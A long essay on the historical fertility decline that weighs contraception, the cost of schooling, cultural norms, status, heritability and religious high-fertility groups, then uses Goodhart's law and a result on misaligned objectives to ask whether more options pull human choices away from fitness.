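In *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, Beach and Hanlon (2023) compared people of British origin in Canada, the United States and South Africa with their neighbours of other origins. After the Bradlaugh–Besant trial of 1877, a British prosecution over a pamphlet on contraception, those of British origin began to have fewer children than their neighbours, although both groups lived in the same economy. The trial is a likely cause because news from Britain would have reached British families more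 easily. But it publicised contraceptive methods as well as making them respectable to discuss, so the comparison shows the combined effect of knowledge and norms.

Language may explain why the decline in births took so long to spread from France to the rest of Europe. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2022), in *Fertility and Modernity*, measured how closely the languages of several hundred European regions were related to French. Between 1830 and 1970, births fell earlier in regions whose languages were closer to French. In Belgium, for example, they fell earlier in French-speaking Wallonia than in Dutch-speaking Flanders. Regions with more education and lower infant mortality also had fewer births, but the link with language remained after accounting for such differences.

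The timing of the fall in births is hard to explain by costs alone. England industrialised first and had many factories and towns by 1850, yet its families stayed large for another 30 years. The linguistic distance between regions predicts the order in which births fell better than it would if each region had simply responded to its own economy. Linguistic distance is an imperfect measure of who learned from whom, though, because regions with similar languages also tend to share a religion and a border.

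*Culture* (Fernández and Fogli, 2009) used migration to separate the effect of what people learn from the effect of where they live. It studied women in the 1970 American census who were born in the United States to foreign-born fathers. These women all faced American wages and prices, but those whose fathers came from countries with high fertility in 1950 had more children. A difference of one standard deviation in the fertility of the father's country was associated with about 0.4 more children per woman. The effect was stronger for groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods, which suggests that women learned from neighbours as well as parents.

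Genes could produce some of this resemblance, as they could in other studies of immigrants' children. They are unlikely to explain much of it, because fertility in many of these countries had changed considerably within two or three generations. Inherited money and schooling are more plausible explanations, but the resemblance remained when Fernández and Fogli adjusted for education and for characteristics of the women's husbands.

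### Do people get the families they want?

People with more resources seem to have fewer children mostly because they choose small families, which means their wants have moved away from reproduction. In rich countries today, a sizeable part of the explanation also seems to be that people would like more children but their circumstances prevent it.

*Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (Pritchett 1994) found that the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries. Women in high-fertility countries mostly wanted large families. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because few mothers will tell an interviewer that they wanted fewer children than they have. Pritchett tried to correct for this and still found a close match between desired and actual fertility.

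In rich countries, people now say they want more children than they have. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 for the ideal number of children in a family, the average answer was 2.7, more than one child above the total fertility rate. But the question is about families in general, and someone may admire large families without wanting one. It is more informative to ask young women how many children they plan to have and later compare their answers with the number they had.

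Beaujouan and Berghammer (2019) studied women born in the early 1970s in 19 European countries and the United States. They compared how many children women in their early twenties intended to have with how many women from the same birth years had by around age 40. In every country, women had fewer children on average than they had planned, and more of them were childless than had planned to be. In most countries, the gap was largest among highly educated women.

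Kaplan and colleagues had predicted something like this. People who spend longer in education and look longer for a suitable partner start their families later, when it is harder to conceive. Contraception then prevents accidental births but doesn't help people who have fewer children than they want. In a group of ten women who each want two children, three might have an extra child by accident without reliable contraception, and two might have one fewer than they wanted, for an average of 2.1. With reliable contraception, nobody has an extra child but two still have one fewer than they wanted, so the average drops to 1.8 even though all ten women still want two children.

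Some people also have fewer children because of money. NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026) describes a woman in Vermont who had her first child at 37 and lost her job four months later. She decided one child was enough, partly because of the cost, but said she might have had more in another era. In a 2025 survey of 14 countries for the UN Population Fund, nearly one in five adults of childbearing age did not expect to have as many children as they wanted, and 39% of respondents named financial limits as a reason for having fewer.

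On the other hand, many people don't want children. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that among childless Americans under 50 who thought they would probably never have children, 57% said a major reason was that they just didn't want to. Only 36% gave cost as a major reason.

The historical decline in births may reflect both a wish for fewer children and a new ability to choose how many to have. Suppose women in some country once had five children, and now plan 2.2 but end up with 1.7. Of the total fall of 3.3, 2.8 is the difference between the old number and the present plan, and 0.5 is the shortfall from that plan. The 2.8 is 85% of the decline, but it may not all come from a change in wants, because the women who had five may never have chosen that number. The demographer Ansley Coale argued in 1973 that births fall only once couples think of family size as something they can decide.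 If a woman in 1800 would have been happy with three children but saw the number as a matter for God, then part of the 2.8 comes from being able to choose.

Plans also depend on circumstances. A woman who says she wants one child may mean that she wants one given her rent, her job and her partner. Economists would call this a choice under constraint. Surveys rarely distinguish it from wanting one child whatever the circumstances, and someone who has lived with the constraint for long enough may no longer notice it.

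### What each explanation accounts for

Contraception explains how far the decline in fertility has gone better than it explains why the decline began. It lets people have sex for decades with hardly any risk of an unplanned child, so even a mild preference for a small family can be enough to produce one. It also helps explain why so many people now have fewer children than they want.

The cost of time and schooling is the best-supported continuing cause, because it explains several separate facts: the fall in births after hookworm treatment, the difference between men and women, and what happened to lottery winners. It also gives the best answer to Vining, which is that rich people had fewer children where becoming rich required long schooling and, for women, a career that was hard to combine with children. It does much less to explain why French peasants started having smaller families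 before English factory workers did.

Norms explain that better, and they also help explain why people who gain little from small families adopt them anyway. According to Red Star News, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that births are now falling quickly among poorer and less educated people too, who used to have much larger families. Schooling has also become more valuable for them, so copying others is probably not the only reason. Norms also cannot explain why anyone first wanted a small family, because people can only copy what others already do.

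The desire for status is the hardest of the four to assess. It would explain why people who could easily afford a third child spend the money on the first two. It also predicts what happened to the Swedish descendants, who rose in social position but not in number. But parents who simply want their children to be healthy, educated and secure would behave much the same, and so far researchers have distinguished the two motives only in models.

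## Whether selection will bring family size back up

Even in countries where most couples stop at one or two children, some have four or five. If the children of these couples also tend to have large families, their descendants will make up more of each generation, and the average family should eventually grow again. For this to happen, four things have to be true:

- People differ in how many children they want, and this affects how many they have.
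- Children inherit part of the difference from their parents, through genes or upbringing.
- People who have more children also have more descendants later on.
- Nothing else shrinks families as fast as this process enlarges them.

Surveys show that people want different numbers of children, and in Uppsala the people with the most children also had the most descendants several generations later. Researchers disagree mainly about how strongly children take after their parents and what else will change.

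### How much children take after their parents

*Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour* (Mills and Tropf, 2024) reviews twin studies from several countries. Most estimate the heritability of the number of children at 24% to 43% for women and 24% to 28% for men. But one American study and studies of some generations of Danes found no genetic influence.

Fewer studies have looked at what people want. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites American research in which the heritability of people's desires, ideals and expectations about children ranged from 24% to 76%. That range is too wide to tell us much, except that genes probably have some effect.

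Twin studies rest on assumptions that may not hold, so *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) compared the DNA of unrelated British and Dutch women instead. Common gene variants accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how many children the women had. In a much larger 2023 study of 785,604 people of European ancestry, Iain Mathieson, Melinda Mills and colleagues found 43 places in the genome linked to the number of children or to childlessness. Several are also linked to age at puberty or menopause, or to sex hormones, so part of what people inherit is probably the ability to have children rather than the wish for them.

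Researchers can also compare parents' family sizes with their children's without using genetic data. In *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, Beaujouan and Solaz (2019) report that the correlation between the two has been between 0.10 and 0.20 in several countries since the late nineteenth century. In France it weakened among people born later in the twentieth century. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that people had about 4% more children for each additional sibling. At that rate, if people with one sibling have 1.8 children on average, people with five siblings should have about 2.1.

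The number of children people want is similarly linked to the size of the family they grew up in. *Determinants of fertility intentions in a low-fertility region of Central Europe* reports a correlation of 0.18 among 1,092 people in western Poland.

These correlations reflect both genes and upbringing, and selection can work through either. But a family can lose a custom in one generation, while people can pass on a gene variant even if it had no effect on them.

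### Why biologists expected almost no heritability

Biologists once had good reason to expect the heritability of family size to be close to zero. If people with one gene variant have 10% more surviving children than everyone else, the variant will go from 1% of the population to 99% in just under a hundred generations. Nearly everyone then has it, so it no longer explains why some people have more children than others. The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that selection should remove genetic differences in fitness in this way, and fitness depends largely on the number of children a person has.

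The expectation of almost no heritability applies only if selection has finished and nothing new has happened. Verweij, Mills and colleagues (2017), in *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*, call this expectation a frequent misinterpretation. New mutations keep adding genetic differences, and a new environment can make existing ones matter. Since the pill, for example, a dislike of looking after babies has had much more effect on how many children a woman has.

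Data on Danish twins fit this account. Collins and Page report that among women born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of family size was nearly zero before births began to fall and rose to as much as 40–50% during the decline. Fisher estimated it at 40% from the family sizes of mothers and daughters.

### Models in which families grow again

Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, object to the common assumption that births will stay low once they have fallen. They suggest that births could rise because selection favours variants that lead to more children, because a large and varied population will not keep to one norm, or because modern life requires more and more resources.

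Collins and Page put numbers on selection. Their model uses the fact that the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. Take ten women with 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 children. They have 1.8 children on average, but the average child grows up in a family of about 2.7, because most children belong to the larger families. Collins and Page assume a heritability of 0.3, so the next generation makes up 0.3 of the gap:

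1.8 + 0.3 × (2.7 − 1.8) ≈ 2.1.

In this example, selection restores replacement fertility in one generation. Collins and Page added the same mechanism to the United Nations' population model. This raised the projected total fertility rate at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 worldwide and from 1.83 to 2.46 in Europe. Projected world population in 2100 rose from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

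I think 0.3 is too high for this purpose. It implies that someone whose parents had one child more than average will have 0.3 more children than average. The correlations between parents' and children's family sizes suggest something closer to 0.1 or 0.2, even though they include the effects of upbringing. With 0.15, the ten women's daughters would average about 1.9 children.

Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured the effect directly in 40 developing countries. He compared average family size with what it would have been if all the women's parents had had the same number of children. Where the total fertility rate was below 3, the greater weight of large families raised it by about 4%, or 0.1 children per woman at a rate of 2.5. That would add up slowly over many generations.

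Other changes can easily hide an effect of this size. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in births in rich countries was the start of a lasting recovery. But the American fertility rate fell from about 1.9 in 2012 to 1.57 in 2025, a drop in 13 years about as large as the rise Collins and Page's model predicts over a generation. The Nordic countries, once considered models for combining work and family, have also had unexpectedly steep falls, according to the Austrian research institute IIASA.

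### Norms that keep changing

Selection can favour people who resist the current reasons for having few children, but those people may not resist new ones. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, built a model in which people acquire lifestyles from their parents and others. When a single new lifestyle lowers births, it first spreads among people who like it. People who keep having large families then become more common, and births recover. If new lifestyles keep arriving quickly, births can stay low.

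For example, a woman might turn down a demanding career because she wants four children. Her daughter might share that wish but marry late because she enjoys travelling, and her granddaughter might decide that good parents have only one child. The economists Kearney and Levine think something like this is happening, and attribute much of the recent fall in births to "shifting priorities", as people have found more ways to live a meaningful life without children.

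Collins and Page accept that new lifestyles, such as very attractive virtual reality, could delay a recovery. But they point out that in rich countries people already control how many children they have, child mortality is close to zero, and women work nearly as much as men. Those changes cannot happen again, so to keep births low, a new lifestyle would have to appeal to people whose families stayed large through all of them. This is a reasonable argument that family size will eventually recover, but it doesn't establish when.

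Vogl's data show that a change in circumstances can reverse the tendency of people from large families to have large families themselves. In the older generations he studied, women with more siblings often had fewer children than other women. Educated parents had once had the largest families, and their educated daughters were among the first to have small ones. A prediction that the large families of the time would come to dominate the population would therefore have been wrong.

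In *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, Henneberg and Rühli (2026) make the opposite prediction about genes. They argue that selection now removes fewer harmful mutations, which is already reducing people's biological ability to have children. Even if they are right about the direction, a few generations is a short time for mutations to build up, so I expect changes in what people want to matter far more this century.

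### When children leave the group

A group with large families can also shrink because its children leave. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, give a simple condition for growth. If F is the average number of daughters per woman in the group and p is the share who grow up to live as their mothers did, the group grows without converts only if

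p × F > 1.

In a hypothetical country of 100,000 women, 1,000 belong to a group whose members have four children each, two of them daughters. The other 99,000 women have 1.5 children each. Nobody joins the group, and daughters who leave it also have 1.5.

- If 60% of daughters leave, p × F is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The group shrinks by a fifth each generation, and so in the end does the whole country.
- If 40% leave, p × F is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The group grows by a fifth each generation and eventually makes the country grow too.

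In both cases, mothers in the group have far more children than replacement requires, and people from large families tend to have large families themselves. The result depends on the share who leave. Even the better case is not very encouraging, because the number of women in the country falls from 100,000 to about 22,000 over nine generations before it starts to rise.

Converts to a high-fertility group help, but they may not be enough to stop the population from shrinking. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, women in the high-fertility group have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom stay in the group. Other women have an average of 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom join it. The population still shrinks by about 1% a generation.

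Groups with large families are also having fewer children. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 had fallen in all but two of 48 mostly poor and middle-income countries. It had also fallen in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but the number fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

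### The Amish and Israel's ultra-Orthodox

Two religious groups easily meet the condition for growth. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology, have roughly six children per woman. About 85% of the children join the church as adults, so p × F is about 0.85 × 3 = 2.55. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies the Amish, estimated that there were about 411,000 of them in 2025, up from about 178,000 in 2000.

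Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, had about 6.5 children per woman in the early 2020s, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Estimates of how many people leave depend on who counts as ultra-Orthodox, but a tenth to a fifth is a reasonable range. Even if a fifth leave, p × F is 0.8 × 3.25 = 2.6. Either group would stop growing only if about two thirds of its children left.

The Amish population doubles about every 21 years. At that rate there would be as many Amish in 200 years as there are Americans today. A small group can therefore matter a great deal if its growth rate holds, but that rate will probably change. Land is expensive, and many Amish men now work in business or for wages instead of farming. Many Haredi men study religious texts full time with state support, which becomes harder to fund as the Haredi share of the population grows. Haredi families are already smaller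 than in the early 2000s, when women had about 7.5 children each.

The Hutterites, who are related to the Amish and live in communal farming colonies, show why it is risky to project such growth. They had about ten children per woman around 1950 but only about half as many a few decades later, although they kept their religion and their colonies. On the other hand, the inclination to leave a strict group may be partly heritable. If so, as people leave, later generations of the group should become more likely to stay.

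I therefore expect selection to push family size up, with much of that pressure coming from groups like these in the countries where they live. But whether average family size will be above replacement in 2100 depends more on norms that nobody has managed to predict.

### Hanson on the dream time and cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson has made two larger claims about the present that centre on low birth rates. He made the first in a 2009 blog post, "This Is the Dream Time". For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and those whose habits did not help them survive and reproduce left few descendants. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live that way too. He thinks wealth and rapid change let us keep beliefs and habits that do not serve reproduction, but only for a brief period in between. In *Future Fertility*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he treats the small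 families of rich countries as an example of such unadaptive behaviour.

The dream time can end only if selection catches up, through genes or culture. Hanson later claimed that selection on culture has become too weak to do this. There used to be many small societies, and those with harmful customs often starved, lost wars or copied more successful neighbours. Today there are only a few large cultures, and they are so rich and peaceful that they rarely die out. Their customs still change quickly, though, and with little selection most changes are likely to do harm, a process Hanson calls cultural drift.

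Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* doubts that selection will soon reverse the fall in births. It finds it suspicious that no such reversal happened during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or during the past few centuries of falling fertility. It accepts that a reversal could happen and would welcome one. But even if the Amish or the Haredim replaced everyone else, it expects their culture would then drift as ours has, unless they were better at limiting change or at keeping up variety and selection.

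The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Beaujouan and Solaz report almost no link between the family sizes of parents and children where people did not deliberately limit their families, so selection could do little to change family size there. Vogl found that the largest families were often the first to shrink, which explains why selection did not stop the modern decline at first. One of the researchers behind the 2018 model replied to Hanson that anyone who expects a long decline has to explain how culture could keep outweighing selection, whose effect builds up every generation. One way is through a steady supply of new lifestyles, as in Kolk and colleagues' model.

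Readers of Overcoming Bias have raised more general objections to the idea of cultural drift. One is that selection can work without whole cultures dying, because people can adopt or drop single customs, much as they choose between the spellings "color" and "colour". That is true, but customs adopted this way can still lead people to have fewer children, as celibacy did among the Shakers, so this kind of selection offers little protection against the harm Hanson has in mind.

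Another reader argued that with only 10 or 20 influential cultures, selection is too noisy for "adaptive" to mean much, and that it would be more honest to say which qualities make a society better. Having so few cultures makes selection less reliable, but not meaningless. I agree with the second point, though, because a culture that spreads is not necessarily a good one to live in. As another reader noted, North Korea's population has grown slightly faster than South Korea's.

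## Whether more options pull choices away from fitness

Hanson's dream time is one version of a more general argument, that the more people have to choose from, the further their choices should move from reproduction. Its premises are roughly these:

- Natural selection shaped people's preferences while their ancestors had a narrow option set, meaning few things they could actually pick.
- Within that set, the options people liked better tended to be better for their fitness.
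- New options break this link.
- People choose what they prefer.

Our ancestors' options were limited in some ways but not all. Nobody could buy sugar in bulk, but any couple who knew that sex causes pregnancy could try to avoid having a child. The link between liking and fitness was probably close for sweet food, but nobody knows how close it was for status. People mostly choose what they prefer, but only among the options they know about, can afford and dare to take.

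Only some new options pull choices away from fitness. The effect depends on whether they are more of the same kind, go beyond the old range, or separate things that used to come together.

### More options of the same kind

Suppose a woman chooses a husband from ten unmarried men in her village. Each man has one score for how much she likes him and another for how many surviving children she could expect to have with him. Both scores are in standard deviations from the average man and follow a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.8.

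If she could see the fitness scores, she could pick the fittest of the ten, whose score would average 1.54. She chooses by liking instead, so the score of the one she picks averages 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23.

Now she moves to a city with a thousand men of the same kind. The best of them would average 3.24, and her favourite averages 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59. Her shortfall from the best possible choice has roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.65, but so has her expected fitness. Even with a correlation of only 0.2, her expected fitness would rise from 0.31 to 0.65.

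She may still be disappointed, because the man who seems best probably seems better than he is. In a 2006 example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best will seem to be worth 0.85 on average. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* points out that choosing by imperfect estimates still beats not choosing whenever some options really are better.

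The result does depend on how wrong her liking can be. Suppose one man in a thousand is a charmer whom she will always pick, although marrying him would be no better than average for her fitness. A group of ten men will hardly ever include a charmer, so her expected fitness stays at about 1.22. A group of a thousand has a 63% chance of including at least one, which reduces her expected fitness to 0.37 × 2.59 ≈ 0.95. With ten thousand men, she is almost certain to marry a charmer and does no better than by picking at random.

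*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this pattern is general. If huge errors are common enough, selecting harder by an imperfect measure can become counterproductive. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the expected true value falls all the way back to the average when, roughly, the errors are independent of the true values and much more prone to extremes.

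In the example, though, the charmers cause the harm, and the large number of men only makes her likely to meet one. If charmers had been common in every village, selection would probably have made women warier of them. So having many options is risky mainly because they are more likely to include something that hardly any of our ancestors met.

### Options beyond the old range

Let x be how much of something a person gets, such as sugar, and suppose she always wants more. Its effect on her fitness, compared with having none, is

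x − x²/20.

If nobody can find more than 8 units, more is always better, and 8 units give 8 − 3.2 = 4.8. The effect peaks at 5 with 10 units and falls to zero at 20. At 25 units it is 25 − 31.25 = −6.25, so someone who can get 25 units and takes them all does worse than someone who takes none.

A close link between x and fitness in the past does not protect her when the range of supplies widens. If ancestral supplies were spread evenly between 0 and 8, the correlation between x and fitness was about 0.99, a much closer link than in the example of the woman and her suitors. If supplies are now spread evenly between 0 and 25, the correlation is about −0.6.

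Selection could not have prevented new options from pulling choices away from fitness, because a want that stops at 10 units and a want that never stops lead to the same behaviour when only 8 units are available. Similarly, gull chicks prefer a banded rod to their parent's bill because their ancestors never encountered such rods, so selection could not act against the preference.

The numbers in this example are invented, and few if any studies have measured the whole curve for a human want. Modern food makes people eat more than they need, but nobody has shown that people have fewer surviving children as a result. The clearest losses of fitness in humans come from contraception, and those losses did not depend on people having more of anything.

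### Sex without children

For most of history, people who wanted only sex usually got children as well. In *The Moral Animal*, which Econlib (2010) quotes, Robert Wright argues that selection designed people to love sex and then to love the babies that resulted, not necessarily to look forward to loving them. In his view, this design faltered only when contraception let people have sex without having children.

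Imagine a couple for whom a year of sex is worth 10 and another baby is worth −2. Assume that sex without contraception always leads to a baby. Without contraception, they can have both, worth 8, or neither, worth 0, so they have the baby. With contraception, they can have sex alone, which is worth 10, so they don't have the baby. Their slight reluctance to have another child made no difference before contraception, so selection had little chance to remove it, but now it decides whether the child is born.

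Pérusse's *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993) found signs among French-Canadian men that more options pull choices away from fitness. Higher-status men had more sex but not more children. Status explained as much as 62% of the variation in how many children the men would have been expected to father without contraception and monogamy. Kanazawa's *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?* found that richer American men also had more sex and more partners, but not more children.

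The 62% seems too high. In small-scale societies, status explains only about 4% of the differences in men's actual reproduction. Men may exaggerate how much sex they have, and frequent sex with a wife who is already pregnant produces no extra children. Richer men in Britain and Sweden do have somewhat more children, but the general pattern is what one would expect if men had kept the old desires and those desires no longer usually led to more children.

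Another Econlib post objects that contraception explains less than people think. Couples could avoid pregnancy long before the pill. The American government issued condoms to its soldiers in the Second World War, and those soldiers came home and started the baby boom.

This is consistent with the example of the couple. If they value another baby at +2 instead of −2, they will have one whether or not they can get contraception. Contraception should therefore reduce births only among people who would rather not have a child at the time.

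Two randomised trials fit this prediction. In one, reported in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025) studied 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso. Some women received vouchers for free contraception for three years, and others got only a 10% discount. The women with vouchers had no fewer births, even among those who had said they couldn't afford contraception. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, about 92% of participants wanted more children, and many wanted six.

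The other trial took place in Michigan clinics and included only women who did not want to become pregnant within a year. In *Does Increasing Financial Access to Contraception in the U.S. Reduce Undesired Pregnancies?*, Bailey, Brito Rebolledo and colleagues (2025) found that vouchers for free or cheaper contraception reduced pregnancies by 16% and abortions by 12% over about two years. Births also seemed to fall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the women would have avoided a birth anyway, by another method or by abortion.

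When Romania's government took such options away, fertility rose sharply and then fell most of the way back. Romanian women had been having an average of 3.9 abortions over their lives when Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime banned most abortions in October 1966. Horga, Gerdts and Potts report in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility* that the total fertility rate jumped from 1.9 to 3.6 within about a year. It then fell to 2.9 in 1970 and 2.2 in the early 1980s, as women found illegal abortions and smuggled contraceptives. By 1989 unsafe abortions were killing 147 women for every 100,000 live births.

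The lasting effect on births was much smaller than the first jump. Pop-Eleches (2010), in *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education, and Fertility*, found that Romanian women who spent most of their childbearing years under the restrictions had about half a child more than they otherwise would have. That is a considerable loss of control for the women, and about the difference between a fertility rate of 1.6 and replacement. But families stayed small mostly because people wanted small families and went to great lengths to have them.

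More options can reduce fitness when they extend beyond the range in which a want was useful, or when they let people get what they want without the part that used to come with it and mattered for reproduction. Adding more options of the old kind should not reduce fitness.

### What lottery winners do with more options

A lottery prize lets people buy more of what is already for sale. If more options of any kind drew people away from reproduction, winners of large prizes should have fewer children than winners of small ones.

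More options don't pull choices away from fitness. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the Swedish study, estimates that each million kronor won, about $140,000, increased the number of children men had over ten years by 0.056, or 13.6%. It again found no clear effect on women.

Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, followed more than 888,000 American lottery winners aged 25 to 44. Those who won more had slightly more births in the following year, but after five years the total number of children was practically the same. The data rule out an increase of even one child per hundred winners for each $100,000 won. The money seems to have let some people start a family sooner.

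These results are evidence against the idea that people have fewer children simply because they can afford more. But they don't show that a whole country would have more children if everyone got richer. The Swedish men who won had more children partly because they spent more years married, and a man who attracts a wife with his winnings may be taking the place of another man. Almost all the winners could get contraception before they won, so the studies don't show what happens when it first becomes available.

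### Goodhart's law

Researchers in economics and AI study a similar problem, known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which this can happen:

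- Regressional: selecting by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The woman with a thousand suitors has this problem, and so does a basketball team that picks players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: selection pushes the measure to values at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, as when someone can get 25 units of sugar.
- Causal: someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' marks has not taught them anything, and a couple who use contraception can have more sex without having more children.
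- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure.

The regressional kind is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but usually mild. The extremal kind is harder to predict, because the measure can track its target closely until it suddenly fails. *Embedded Agency* compares the first to estimating a value inside the range of one's data, and the second to guessing a value outside it.

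The adversarial kind suggests a reason to expect new options in particular to pull choices away from fitness. These options are not a random sample of what could exist. For example, a snack company tests recipes and keeps the ones people buy again, so the snacks that reach the shops have been selected for how much people want them and not for how they affect the buyer's number of grandchildren.

Goodhart's law applies only partly to human wants. Manheim and Garrabrant assume that someone has a goal and uses the measure to pursue it. A basketball coach wants to win and would be sorry to learn that he had relied too much on height. Nobody adopted sweetness or sex as a measure of fitness, and a woman who enjoys both and has no children may have nothing to regret. The law helps explain how the correlation between wants and fitness breaks down, but it doesn't show that anyone has failed.

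### Leaving something off the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a stronger result about a robot that pursues only some of its owner's goals. The mathematics applies to any chooser and gives precise conditions under which wanting only some of the things that matter must lead to a bad outcome.

Suppose a person's fitness is the sum of the amounts she has of four things: food, status, care for children and help for relatives. Because her time and energy are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Her fitness is highest when she has 5 of each, for a total of 20.

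Now suppose she wants only food and status. Where these are scarce, she might get 1 of each and spend the rest of her effort on her family, with 7 each for children and relatives, for a total of 16. As food and status become easier to get, she shifts her effort towards them. The total rises as high as 20, then falls to 14.1 as she keeps shifting effort until she has about 7.1 each of food and status and nothing for her family.

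In the general theorem, the true value eventually falls below any level one cares to name if these conditions hold:

- The list leaves out at least one thing that matters, and it never changes.
- The chooser always counts more of each listed thing as better.
- More of one thing eventually requires less of another, and far enough along, the exchange is no longer worth it. Formally, the states that are both possible and at least as good as any given level must form a compact set, one that is closed and has no part stretching off to infinity.
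- Something the list leaves out can fall far enough.
- The chooser keeps going until the listed things are as high as they can be.

The condition on trade-offs is also necessary. Without it, some incomplete lists need not lead to disaster.

People meet some of these conditions better than others. Time and money are limited, so people can't spend the same hour at the office and with their children. But most people's wants include their children, at least once they have them. People also get full, get tired and change their minds, so they rarely push anything to its limit. The loss is also limited for humans, because nobody can have fewer than zero children.

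Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that disaster is no longer guaranteed if the chooser leaves the unlisted things unchanged, or if someone keeps revising the list. If the revisions are careful and the chooser doesn't waste resources, each small step can be an improvement. Natural selection revises people's wants, but far more slowly than new products appear.

### What pulls the other way

Satiation helps even if inaccurate. In the sugar example, someone who feels full at 12 units gets 12 − 7.2 = 4.8, the same as when the supply ran out at 8. The people in Hall's trial overate on the ultra-processed diet, but they too stopped before the food ran out. Satiation works less well for status, since there is always someone with a higher rank.

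A direct want for children protects people from the effects of unbundling, and explains why free contraception made so little difference in Burkina Faso. But people seem to want a few children to bring up rather than as many descendants as possible. Sperm banks usually pay their donors, when they could charge them if men wanted descendants as such.

Foresight lets people anticipate results that their wants don't account for. Extra options could never reduce the fitness of Samuelson and Swinkels's ideal chooser, who wants only descendants and fully understands her world. For everyone else, foresight helps reproduction only if they want children. A woman who wants children may start trying earlier if she knows that conceiving gets harder after 35, while one who doesn't can avoid sex on the days she knows she is fertile.

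Norms can keep people from using an available option. *Media, Social Pressure, and Combating Misinformation* (2023) reports another experiment in Burkina Faso, in which 800 women received radios in areas without a family planning campaign. Their use of contraception fell by 5.2 percentage points, mostly among those who had wanted fewer children. This suggests that the broadcasts increased the social pressure on them. The Amish restrict technology more openly and have large families. But media can also spread norms that favor smaller families, as Brazilian soap operas did.

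Fertility treatment also separates sex from children, by letting people have a child without sex. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and millions have followed. Treatment raises the fitness of couples who cannot otherwise conceive, and they use it because they want a baby. It does not offset the effect of contraception across the whole population, because far more people use contraception, and some people need treatment because they put off having children.

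### Options that change the wants

In the examples so far, people's options changed but their wants stayed the same. Some new options also change what people want. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which people take to lose weight, work partly by reducing appetite. They mimic a hormone that the gut releases after a meal.

John Blundell and colleagues tested semaglutide in a 2017 trial that *Nutrition Strategies for Next‐Generation Incretin Therapies* summarises. Thirty adults with obesity took the drug for twelve weeks and a placebo for another twelve, without knowing which was which. At the end of each period they could eat as much as they liked for a day. They ate 24% less on semaglutide, or about 730 fewer kcal. According to *Targeting Multiple Gut‐Brain Pathways in Obesity*, they also felt less hungry, had fewer cravings and found food less pleasant.

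The drugs also seem to affect which foods people want. *A Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Malnutrition and Metabolic Failure* reports that people taking tirzepatide, a related drug, had a weaker preference for 10 of 12 food categories, especially those high in fat and sugar. But *Changes in food preferences and ingestive behaviors after glucagon-like peptide-1 analog treatment* describes a 1998 study in which a similar drug did not significantly change the mix of fat, protein and carbohydrate that people chose.

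It is less clear how long the change lasts. *Beyond Weight Loss* describes a two-year trial in which 88 people on semaglutide and 86 on a placebo answered questions about their cravings. Those on the drug still found cravings easier to control after 104 weeks, but their scores for hunger and fullness were better only at week 20. *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation* describes another study, in which the drug's effect on appetite was no longer statistically significant by week 40. People who have lost a lot of weight normally get hungrier, so a drug that keeps their hunger where it was may still be having an effect.

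In the sugar example, such a drug would make someone stop at perhaps 12 units instead of 25. This would bring her behaviour closer to what served fitness in the past, even though she takes the drug for her health or looks. None of these trials recorded how many children participants had, so nobody knows whether the drug would raise her fitness today.

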